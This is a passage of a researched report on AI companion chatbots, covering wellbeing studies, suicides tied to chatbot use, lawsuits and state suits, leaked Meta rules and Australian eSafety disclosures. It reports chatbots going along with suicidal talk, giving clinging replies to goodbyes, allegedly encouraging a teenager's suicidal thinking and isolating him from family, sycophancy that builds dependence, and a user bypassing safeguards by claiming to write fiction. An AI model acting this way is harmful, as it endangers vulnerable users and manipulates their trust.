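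Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that people are isolated before they turn to chatbots for companionship. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship and told their chatbots more about themselves. If chatbots were making up for missing friends, companionship use should have weakened the link between having few close ties and low wellbeing, but it did not.

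Following the same people over time lets researchers account for how they felt at the start. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start predicted heavier use a year later, which went with slightly lower wellbeing. This indirect link was 0.03 standard deviations for intensity of use, too small to notice in any one person. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later.

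Less time with other people seemed to account for much of the link between current use and wellbeing. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But the researchers measured all three in that survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing their friends less.

The follow-up also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the recruitment site. The heaviest users at the start were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but the study still has the least information about these users.

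### Randomized trials

A randomized trial avoids reverse causation because people are assigned a chatbot at random. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, or about 11 a day each. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

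The voice versions seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to lower dependence. In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) concluded that the effects of voice varied with users' initial emotional state and how long they used the chatbot.

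The trial's most worrying result was that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how much to use it. As with the surveys, this result therefore doesn't show whether heavier use caused these problems or resulted from them.

Kirk and colleagues ran a larger trial and varied how strongly the chatbot's replies encouraged a relationship with the user, the trait that matters most for companions. They altered Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, with a steering vector, which is a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to shift its replies in a chosen direction. Adding the vector made the model warm, chatty and quick to talk about its supposed feelings and experiences, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The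 researchers varied the vector's strength to create five versions, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with the unaltered model at 0.

The 2,028 British adults in the main trial each talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK politics, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier sessions. The table compares people who used the two warm versions with those who used the two cold ones. The first eight rows are in points on 100-point scales, and the last two are in standard deviations.

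| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How likeable it was, average over the month | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was, average over the month | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
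| Wish to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 (could be chance) |

People enjoyed the warm versions more at first, but the difference shrank by more than half over the month. Sadness at the end of conversations grew, especially in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, about twice the rate among people in a separate study who had talked to it only once.

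Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing combined) or social health (loneliness and social connection combined). The estimate for emotional health was uncertain by only 0.05 standard deviations either way, so a large benefit or harm to the average person over one month is very unlikely.

The topic had a small effect. People who talked about emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who talked about politics. That difference would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 down about two places. Compared with people who had chatted only once, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the emotional conversations were a missed opportunity more than a direct harm. They did not assign people at random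 between the two studies, so the comparison with people who had chatted only once is weaker.

They also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles the early stages of dependence. It appeared in 23% of participants, but the researchers sorted people into four groups by whether wanting and liking rose or fell, and random drift would put about a quarter in each. The difference between conditions is better evidence. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when warmth was combined with emotional conversations, as it would be in a companion app.

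Attachment and enjoyment both peaked at a strength of about 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. A company that tuned its chatbot for maximum engagement would therefore unintentionally end up close to the setting that creates the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about 0.3.

The participants were ordinary adults who followed a schedule, not people who had sought out a companion, and their chatbot had no name or backstory. The trial was also too small to detect rare harms. Even if all 2,028 participants had used a warm version, a serious harm that affects one user in 1,000 would have affected about two of them.

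### Relief from loneliness

The best evidence of benefit comes from experiments by De Freitas, who also led the study of manipulative goodbyes, and colleagues. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, talking to a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-based AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. That is a real benefit for someone who is alone and has no friend to talk to. The benefit also appeared over a week of use, and feeling heard seemed to explain it.

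Human contact may still work better when it is available. The same review describes a study in which people texted daily with either a companion chatbot or a randomly assigned peer, and texting the peer reduced loneliness more. The comparison favored the humans because the pairs had first met briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

A companion's effects may also depend on its purpose. In a six-week study, students given a companion designed to support wellbeing improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who did not receive one. This encouraging result does not show that an app built for romance or role-play would have the same effect.

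Many of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed described emotional support, less loneliness and better moods. They also reported excessive use, emotional dependence and withdrawal from other people, and some worried that chatbots had changed what they expected of human relationships. Among the American teenagers who had used companions, 39% said they had applied social skills from those conversations in real life, such as how to start a conversation or express a feeling. Of these teenagers, 80% spent more time with friends than with AI companions and 6% spent less, but a third had at some point discussed something important with a companion instead of a person.

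The trials made different comparisons, so they don't quite support the conclusion that companions help for a week and stop helping after a month. De Freitas and colleagues compared a companion with other ways of spending the time, Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones, and the OpenAI trial compared versions of ChatGPT. A trial in which every group uses a chatbot can show that warmth or a human-sounding voice adds nothing to wellbeing after a month, but not whether using a chatbot is better than using none.

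The mood boost from a warm chatbot faded during Kirk and colleagues' trial, and nobody has shown that a general companion app makes people less lonely after several months. A trial that gave lonely people either a companion app or nothing for six months would be far more informative than another survey.

On current evidence, people are most likely to benefit if they have nobody to talk to at that moment and use the chatbot in addition to the contact they already have, and most likely to be harmed if they see less of other people as their use grows. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reaches a similar view from earlier research, in which heavy, dependent use worsened loneliness mainly among people who already lacked support. Unfortunately, the same people may be in both groups at different times. Someone with no friends nearby has the most to gain from an evening's company, but also the fewest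 relationships to fall back on if the chatbot takes up their evenings.

### Whether the heaviest users are the most vulnerable

Phang and colleagues ran an automated analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. An average across all users would hide almost anything that happened to this group.

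Among American children, heavier users of AI are lonelier. The table uses Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, which counts search summaries and homework tools as AI, along with chatbots. The last column combines the other two to show how the lonely children are distributed across levels of use.

| How often they use AI | Share of all children | Share who feel lonely at least sometimes | Share of all lonely children |
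|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 24% | 54% | 29% |
| Weekly | 28% | 47% | 30% |
| Monthly | 21% | 44% | 21% |
| Less often or never | 27% | 33% | 20% |

Children who use AI daily are much more likely to be lonely than those who rarely use it, but 71% of the lonely children are not daily users, and nearly half of the daily users are not lonely. Common Sense Media notes that lonely children may be turning to AI for support, or that relying on it may be displacing healthier ways of coping. Daily users are about twice as likely as AI users overall to say that a month without AI would be hard (42% against 20%).

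What people use a chatbot for seems to be a better sign of vulnerability than how much they use it. Among the adults on Character.AI, having few close friends or relatives was unrelated to how intensively they used the app but predicted using it for companionship. Non-binary users reported less intensive use than women but were more likely to use the app mainly for companionship.

Vulnerable young people also appear more likely to choose companion apps. In Australia, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used an AI companion, compared with 7% of children without a disability. Among teenagers, 27% of those who were gay, bisexual, otherwise sexually diverse or still working out their sexuality had used one, compared with 8% of those who were straight. The first group had only 96 teenagers, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Teenagers in that group were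 also more likely than straight teenagers to have had a potentially harmful or inappropriate exchange with a chatbot. A companion app is therefore likely to have more vulnerable users than a general-purpose chatbot of the same size, even before anyone has spent long on it.

This limits what time-based safeguards can do. A notice after an hour of continuous use, like Character.AI's, reaches people who stay for long sessions but misses an isolated user who opens the app for 20 minutes each night and confides only in the chatbot.

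## Deaths and lawsuits as evidence

Even the largest trial of companion-like chatbots was too small to detect rare harms. The public usually learns of them when a family reads a dead relative's chatbot messages and takes them to a newspaper or a court.

### Three deaths

In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a father of two in his thirties. He had spent about six weeks confiding his fears about climate change to Eliza, a character on Chai. His widow showed the paper the conversations, in which Eliza seemed jealous of her and went along with his talk of dying. She believed he would still be alive without them. Chai's founders told the magazine *Vice* that they had since added a crisis message. One of them said it would be wrong to blame the underlying open model, because Chai itself had tuned the chatbot to be more emotional, fun and engaging. This was an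 unusually frank answer from a company that was publishing its engagement experiments the same month, but it does not show that the tuning produced the replies the man received. No lawsuit over the death is publicly known, so nobody has questioned the company about it under oath.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, chiefly one based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October, and her lawyers filed excerpts from the chats. According to Futurism, she alleged that the chatbots had sexually and emotionally abused her son, leading to obsessive use, mental suffering and his death. *The New York Times* published an exchange in which the character told him not to hurt himself and said in the same reply that it would die if it lost him.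 That reply resembles the clinging replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion chatbots, but a safety test might count it as protective.

Character.AI said it cared deeply about users' safety. Its main defense in court was that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output even if someone dies as a result. The case ended before a trial could test either side's account of the facts.

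Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts by November. He died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 and filed his chat logs as evidence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking, gave him harmful information and talked him out of confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged his messages repeatedly and that the company did nothing.

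OpenAI called the death devastating and denied responsibility. It said that Adam had shown risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, had found information elsewhere, and had got around safeguards by saying he was writing a character. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use.

The family's lawyers and OpenAI's lawyers picked the worst and best passages from the same log, and both sets can be genuine. Judging the chatbot's record of more than 100 referrals would require counting how many messages in the whole log called for one. The record would be good if the count were 150 but poor if it were 1,000. Even a high referral rate would not rule out harm, because the tests with simulated users showed that a chatbot can give a referral and do harm in the same conversation.

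The allegation about flags also seems to conflict with the report in *Khaleej Times* that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm in 2025. Both could be true if a moderation tool scored messages automatically and nobody used the scores, in which case a better detector would not have helped.

### From a single death to a rate or a cause

These cases establish that the failures seen in tests also happen to real people. They give no idea how often.

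The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about nine per 100,000 people a year. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in late 2025. At the global rate, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of those people would have talked to it about their plans. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by 1%, there would be about 720 more or fewer deaths a year, but the deaths it prevented would not lead to lawsuits. Private suits against OpenAI number in the dozens and cover many harms besides suicide, so counting them cannot show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the suicide rate.

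Causation is difficult even in one case. In a civil trial, the plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose heavy use of a chatbot raised deaths in some group of users from 10 to 15. The product would be responsible for five deaths, but the chance that it caused any particular one of the 15 would be only a third. On statistics alone, every family would lose. The risk has to more than double before the odds favor the plaintiff:

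*probability of causation = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk*

Nobody knows the relative risk for companion chatbots, which is one reason lawyers rely so heavily on transcripts. A transcript can show that a person's thinking changed during the conversations, or that they had already made up their mind.

Medical history matters for the same reason. OpenAI stresses Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. Mathias Habib's family sued in October 2026 over his death at 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group that represents the family, writes that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause. If that is right, it removes the most obvious alternative explanation, though teenagers can hide distress. A prior illness doesn't clear the company, because a chatbot can make an existing crisis worse and crisis safeguards exist for people with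 such histories.

### What plaintiffs have to prove

Four legal theories recur in these cases. The details vary by state.

| Theory | What the plaintiff has to show | Example for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product's design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury. Many states also require proof that a safer design was feasible. | The app lets a child into a romantic role-play without an age check. |
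| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger and did not adequately tell users about it. | Parents get no warning that children may become emotionally reliant. |
| Negligence | The company owed the user a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused harm. | The company ignores its own alerts about a user in crisis. |
| Deceptive practice | The company misled consumers about something that mattered to them. | The company advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers when it knows otherwise. |

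Bereaved families rely mostly on the first three, all of which require them to link the product to the injury. States usually rely on the fourth, which often lets them win penalties by showing that a company's claims were misleading, without proving that a chatbot caused anyone's death. A state's victory would therefore be stronger evidence that a company misled people than that its product harmed them.

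Design claims depend on whether a chatbot counts as a product, like a car, or as speech, like a novel. A court first faced that question for a companion app in Garcia's case. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the case on May 21, 2025. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in a conversation. According to an Associated Press story carried by Cheddar, she also let Garcia pursue Google for its alleged role in developing the app. But she accepted that Character.AI could invoke its users' right to receive the chatbots' output.

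When a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law would then allow a claim. The ruling therefore does not establish whether the app harmed Sewell Setzer. In *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Tech Justice Law nevertheless called the decision historic because it let the group argue that the language model itself was a defective product.

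FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from an American free-speech organization, objects that the judge gave the constitutional question only a cursory look and that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. A novelist, for example, is not liable when a reader imitates a character. The objection is strong against a claim over one line of dialogue, but much weaker against a claim that the app admitted a 14-year-old without checking his age, because admitting him expresses no idea. A clinging reply from the chatbot falls between the two, since it consists of words but may result from the company's choice of training reward. Conway's distinction gives little guidance on such cases.

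Companies have a second possible defense in Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The defense fits chatbots less well than social networks, because the company's own model generates a chatbot's replies. Courts have rejected it for chatbots, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026).

*Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story reprinted by Egypt Independent, reports that Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's. No jury heard her claims, and the companies did not publish the terms. A company may settle because its defense is weak or because it wants to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the settlement is poor evidence of fault. It also ended the most likely way for Character.AI's internal messages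 to become public. The company's bankruptcy now complicates any remaining claims.

### The states' lawsuits

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that when the company filed for bankruptcy that October, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any buyer would have to deal with child safety and privacy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a blog post on the filing, the attorneys general wrote that the company had marketed the app as harmless entertainment while knowing that its chatbots posed serious risks. Their notice reserved a right to object and made no new legal claim. Some of its evidence came from Kentucky's complaint, so the many signatures are not evidence of as many separate investigations.

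By late November 2026, eleven states had sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users.

| Date in 2026 | States | Main allegations | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida | ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide | penalties that could run into billions, and personal liability for Altman |
| October 14 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | OpenAI misled the public about safety, and ChatGPT's agreeable manner wins trust that it then abuses | changes to ChatGPT, penalties, damages and limits on self-improving models |
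| October 23 | Texas | OpenAI deceived Texans about safety and broke a law on protecting children online | a block on minors' access, and outside approval of new models |
| November 17 | Oregon | OpenAI markets ChatGPT as safe for children while knowing it lacks guardrails | stronger safeguards and at least $2.035 billion |

California also sued OpenAI in November, but over cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

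Engagement is central to the October 14 suits, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states treat ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency. OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025 supports part of this claim, but the company described it as a mistake, and the states would need internal evidence to show intent. Their wider argument, that OpenAI promised more safety than it delivered, is easier to prove because it rests on the company's public statements, including a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which the states say it did not keep.

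Eight complaints are also weaker evidence than they appear. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states had coordinated, used the same lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa's petition relies in part on earlier private suits, including those of parents who say ChatGPT encouraged their child's suicide. An allegation about one death can therefore appear in several official documents without anyone checking it again.

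The allegations may also be out of date. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that all the incidents in the eight complaints may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced its separate version for teenagers. The states respond that the current product is not clearly any safer. Oregon's lawyers went further, writing that the new version's safeguards are easy to bypass and that it did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Outsiders can test that claim, so it is more useful than another excerpt from a 2025 conversation. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, also told OPB that no specific incident in the state had prompted the suit, which would defeat a wrongful-death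 claim but does not prevent one for deception.

Politics may have influenced who sued whom. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued on October 14 are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, was running for the US Senate with financial backing from Elon Musk, whose company makes the rival chatbot Grok. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, reports that Texas had taken no action against Musk. Grok did poorly in the tests with simulated users, so the choice of defendant is a bad guide to which product is most dangerous, though Texas's allegations could still be true.

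States have another reason to sue together. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media, and to stronger safety measures on Facebook and Instagram.

OpenAI replied to the eight suits that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections," such as parental controls and break reminders, that many other products lack. It conceded that no system can be perfect and asked for rules that apply to the whole industry. OpenAI didn't address in its reply what it knew before it added those protections. It did not immediately comment on the Texas and Oregon suits.

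### What internal documents show

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over emails, meeting notes and test results, a process called discovery. Most of this material stays confidential. The public sees only what one side chooses to file and a judge agrees to unseal, so the published documents, like the chat logs, are a selected sample. They can still show whether the company knew of the risks, which no outside test can do.

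Little evidence of this kind is public for Character.AI. Kentucky's lawyers used the company's account records. In written testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) cited court filings and 2023 interviews with Noam Shazeer, a co-founder. Interviews can show what a founder wanted to build, but not whether anyone at the company warned him about it.

The Raines allege that OpenAI weakened a safeguard in ChatGPT to keep people talking. They say the company dropped a protocol that ended conversations about suicide and instructed the model to assume that users had good intentions. The change can also be defended, because a chatbot that breaks off the moment someone mentions suicide leaves that person alone. Messages from the people who made the decision could show why they made it.

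The fullest public record concerns Meta. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of a leaked rulebook of more than 200 pages, which Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved. The rulebook set out what staff and contractors should accept from the company's chatbots, and it allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. A spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the examples were mistaken and contradicted the company's policies, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

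A company rulebook that allows chatbot characters to flirt with children is stronger evidence against the company than a transcript of a character doing so. The company can say that the model malfunctioned in the transcript, but if its own rules list such replies as acceptable, it has no reason to have filters or reviewers stop them. The rulebook does not show how many children had such conversations.

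The second set of documents came from New Mexico. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta in 2023 over the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms, and in January 2026 a court filing by the state made internal messages about chatbots public. Reuters reported their contents:

- In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic characters presented as under 18. The company's global head of safety agreed.
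- Notes from a meeting that February record that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted the rules to be less restrictive than staff had proposed and to emphasize choice. According to another message, he also wanted to keep explicit conversations away from younger teenagers.
- In March, an employee wrote that staff had pushed for a parental control to switch the chatbots off, and that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

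Stone accused New Mexico of cherry-picking. He said the documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not create underage characters for romance. The February message supports him on the first point but doesn't rebut the complaint about parental controls.

These documents show that Meta knew about the risk, since its safety staff named it more than a year before the leak and proposed a specific remedy. They are weaker evidence that Meta traded safety for growth, because they are employees' accounts of what Zuckerberg wanted, and the reason those employees gave for his position was freedom of choice. None of the reported messages includes an estimate of how much a parental control would reduce use. Reuters separately reported, citing unnamed people, that Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.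 That complaint is closer to a concern about engagement, but the account is second-hand.

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and awarded $375 million. The trial was mainly about Facebook and Instagram as social networks, so the jury did not decide whether Meta's chatbots had harmed anyone.

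## What companies have had to disclose about safety staff and systems

Legal discovery covers one company at a time, and most of what it produces stays confidential. A regulator can ask several companies the same questions and publish a summary of their answers, as Australia's eSafety did with Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI, a smaller service where users could turn on adult material. Its findings, published in March 2026, cover July to September 2025 and include how many people at each company worked on safety.

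### Why answers to a legal notice are different

eSafety sent the four companies legal notices on October 16, 2025. Each had to explain how it was meeting the Basic Online Safety Expectations, a government standard for the reasonable steps an online service should take to keep Australians safe. The questions were mainly about children, but most of the answers describe the whole service worldwide, so they also bear on adult users. The four were among the companion services most popular with Australian children. eSafety pointed out that services it had not asked might be safer or less safe.

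Civil penalties back the notices, according to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*, so a company takes a risk if it stays silent. (The maximum of A$49.5 million that eSafety mentioned when it released the findings applies to a separate set of industry codes.)

The choice of questions probably matters more than the penalty. A company that writes its own safety report can describe its best safeguard and omit those it lacks. Nomi and Chub AI would have been very unlikely to volunteer that they had nobody dedicated to trust and safety, as would Chai that it took no action when it found users below its minimum age. The notices also fixed the period and definitions, so the four companies' answers are easier to compare than press releases would be.

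Companies had to answer eSafety's questions, but their answers may still be wrong or imprecise. eSafety did not test any of the systems, published summaries instead of full answers, and withheld some sensitive details. In November 2026, eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant argued that company policies and assurances cannot establish whether safeguards work, and that regulators need the power to examine systems themselves, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

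### What the four companies reported

The table covers self-harm, which eSafety defined to include suicide and eating disorders. eSafety also asked about pornography and child sexual abuse material.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff, September 30, 2025 | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Age assurance | no robust check | no robust check | no robust check | no robust check |
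| Filters on users' messages | all models | 33% of models, with none on 22% | 50% of models | none |
| Filters on the chatbot's replies | all relevant models | all relevant models except one with an outside host | some models, but the figures conflict | none |
| Crisis referral after a message about self-harm | yes | no, though Chai's own account differs | no | no |
| Red-teaming | all models in use | all models in use | some models | some models |
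| Confirmed user reports about self-harm, July to September 2025 | 642 | 28 | 2 | no figure, as its terms did not mention self-harm |

On age, all four relied on app store ratings, on users declaring their own age, or on both.

In the row on users' messages, Chai's percentages are missing for one model that an outside partner ran and for others that eSafety considered irrelevant to the question. The partner checked users' messages but not the model's replies.

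It is unclear whether Chai directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. eSafety concluded that it did not, but Chai told eSafety that a separate model answered such messages and provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". Chai may have been describing a system it had not finished introducing. Elsewhere in its answers, it said it was rolling out a way to refuse and redirect these messages, and eSafety listed real-time redirection among the changes companies made or planned after the notices.

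The share of Nomi's models that lacked a self-harm filter for replies is 17% in the main text of the findings but 83% in the description of the accompanying chart. All of Nomi's percentages are close to multiples of one sixth, so it probably had six models, and either one or five of them lacked the filter.

Percentages of models are also a poor measure of protection, because a little-used model counts as much as the one that handles most conversations. Half of Nomi's models, including its own proprietary model, had no self-harm filter on users' messages. The share of messages that pass through a filter would be a much better measure. eSafety also counted only models in regular use, not those in testing. Judging by its percentages, Chai appears to have counted only about nine models, although it was deploying more than 100 a week in early 2025.

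Chai said it red-teamed each model before release and kept testing all models in use. At 100 models a week, a team of 6.5 people would have to test about 15 each every week, so the testing must have been largely automatic or limited to major releases. Nomi said it tested its own model with thousands of beta testers and held back models that failed its self-harm tests. Chub AI red-teamed some models but changed nothing as a result, so the exercise was close to worthless as a safeguard.

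Chub AI chose models that it believed were less likely to produce adult content, but it had nothing in place to catch bad replies. Chai told eSafety that it used a reward model to prevent harmful replies, but the findings do not show how much weight Chai gives to harm when it chooses a reply.

### How Character.AI's safeguards compare with outside tests

Character.AI described by far the most complete safety system of the four. It said it filtered messages and replies, red-teamed every model in use and referred people to help. A few months later, it still did badly in MIRROR-Eval, the test in which simulated users had suicidal thoughts or a suicide plan.

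The way it referred users to crisis help suggests a reason. For adults, Character.AI compared each message with a list of terms related to suicide and self-harm, and directed the user to help if it found a match. This check could catch only messages that contained a listed term. For users under 18, a classifier also checked the chatbot's replies.

In MIRROR-Eval, the three Character.AI characters and Replika gave a referral in only 43 of 240 conversations about a suicide plan. Even if all 43 came from Character.AI's characters, that would be 24% of their 180 conversations. The company may have changed the system between September 2025 and the tests, but more likely it truthfully reported a safeguard that doesn't work very well.

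Character.AI has since closed open-ended chat to under-18s, which also retired the version with stronger crisis detection. A teenager who passes as an adult now gets the adult version. Unless the company has extended the stronger detection to all users, that teenager has weaker crisis detection than before.

None of the four companies supplied a detection rate, the figure that matters most for estimating missed cases. Chub AI had no error rates for its tools. Nomi had once known the rates for some tools but no longer recorded them. Chai graded its tools' error rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it measured precision and recall (the detection rate), so it seems to have had the figure for at least some filters, but eSafety did not publish it.

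Chai's answer looks especially thin next to the precise retention figures in its published experiments. Part of the difference is that retention is easier to measure, since software can count returning users automatically, whereas a person has to read conversations to find the crises a filter missed. But a company that can run 100 experiments a week has ample resources to read a few thousand conversations a year.

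eSafety also asked about sentiment analysis, software that judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral and can therefore notice a conversation turning dark. None of the companies used it. Chai said it avoided the technique on purpose because it suits fiction badly, and used a classifier that looks for the user's intent instead. This is a reasonable objection, as a tragic story is full of negative sentences and would set off constant false alarms. Character.AI said it was developing a version of its own. Nomi argued that a well-trained language model learns to notice distress by itself, which may be true but leaves the company with no separate check if the model gets it wrong.

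### Users per member of safety staff

Character.AI's 37 people had quite different jobs:

- 11 moderators on contract
- 5 moderators on the company's own staff
- 5 engineers who spent at least half their time on trust and safety
- 16 others who were neither moderators nor engineers

eSafety judged this a substantial part of the company's workforce but a limited number for so many users. Nomi had only seven staff in all. It told eSafety that people there did spend time on trust and safety, but that it was nobody's particular job.

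Dividing users by staff gives a rough idea of the load on each person:

| Company | Users | Trust and safety staff | Users per member of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 20 million a month | 37 | 540,000 |
| Chai | 10 million, with no period given | 6.5 | 1.5 million |
| Chai | 1.4 million a day | 6.5 | 215,000 |

The 20 million figure for Character.AI circulated both before and after the staff count. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania still put the number at over 20 million in a May 2026 complaint.

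Comparing Chai's daily users per member of staff with Character.AI's monthly users misleadingly makes Chai's load look lighter, because many people who use an app in a given month don't open it on a given day. If one in five of Character.AI's monthly users did, it would have had 4 million daily users, or about 108,000 per member of staff, half of Chai's figure. The companies also seem to have counted staff differently. Chai's total includes half a person, which suggests that it added up fractions of people's time, while Character.AI appears to have counted each part-time safety engineer as one. If those five engineers spent exactly half their time on safety, Character.AI's total would be 34.5, with about 580,000 monthly users per member of staff.

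The figure of 37 safety staff is probably out of date. Character.AI cut its headcount to save money, and many employees left because they doubted the company would survive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which summarizes reporting on the chief executive's court declaration. By October 2026, the app had about 12 million monthly users. The number of users per safety employee would have fallen to about 320,000 if all 37 remained, but would have been the same as before if only 22 did. No count of the remaining safety staff is public.

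Money doesn't fully explain the small numbers of safety staff. If the 37 safety staff cost an average of $100,000 a year each, which is a guess, they cost about $310,000 a month. Bot Mutiny reports that Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025. Doubling the safety team would have cost roughly 3% of that, though the company was losing money every month and would have had to justify even this expense.

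### What staff numbers miss

Automatic filters do most of the moderation on any large service, so a company with few staff and a good filter could be safer than one with many moderators and a bad filter. Character.AI's moderators could not have read more than a small part of the activity on the app. If all 16 spent 30 hours a week reading alarms, at five minutes each, they could get through about 5,800 a week. The hypothetical service with one million weekly users produced nearly twice that many. The moderators could not have inspected all the characters either. Users have created over 18 million of them, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, which is more than a million per moderator.

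User reports were more manageable. Character.AI confirmed 5,333 reports about self-harm, pornography and child sexual abuse material in the three months, or about 26 a week for each moderator. Staff also had to read an unknown number of reports that turned out to be unfounded. Still, the team's size is consistent with a company whose staff read what users report and leave almost everything else to software.

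However, user reports are a bad way to find people in crisis. Someone confiding in a character has little reason to report it, particularly if the character agrees with them. The number of reports is also a poor measure of harm. Character.AI had about 32 confirmed self-harm reports per million monthly users, and Chai had fewer than 3 per million users. Chai's chatbots could have been safer, but its users might equally have found the reporting system hard to use. Chai later told eSafety about upgrades to that system.

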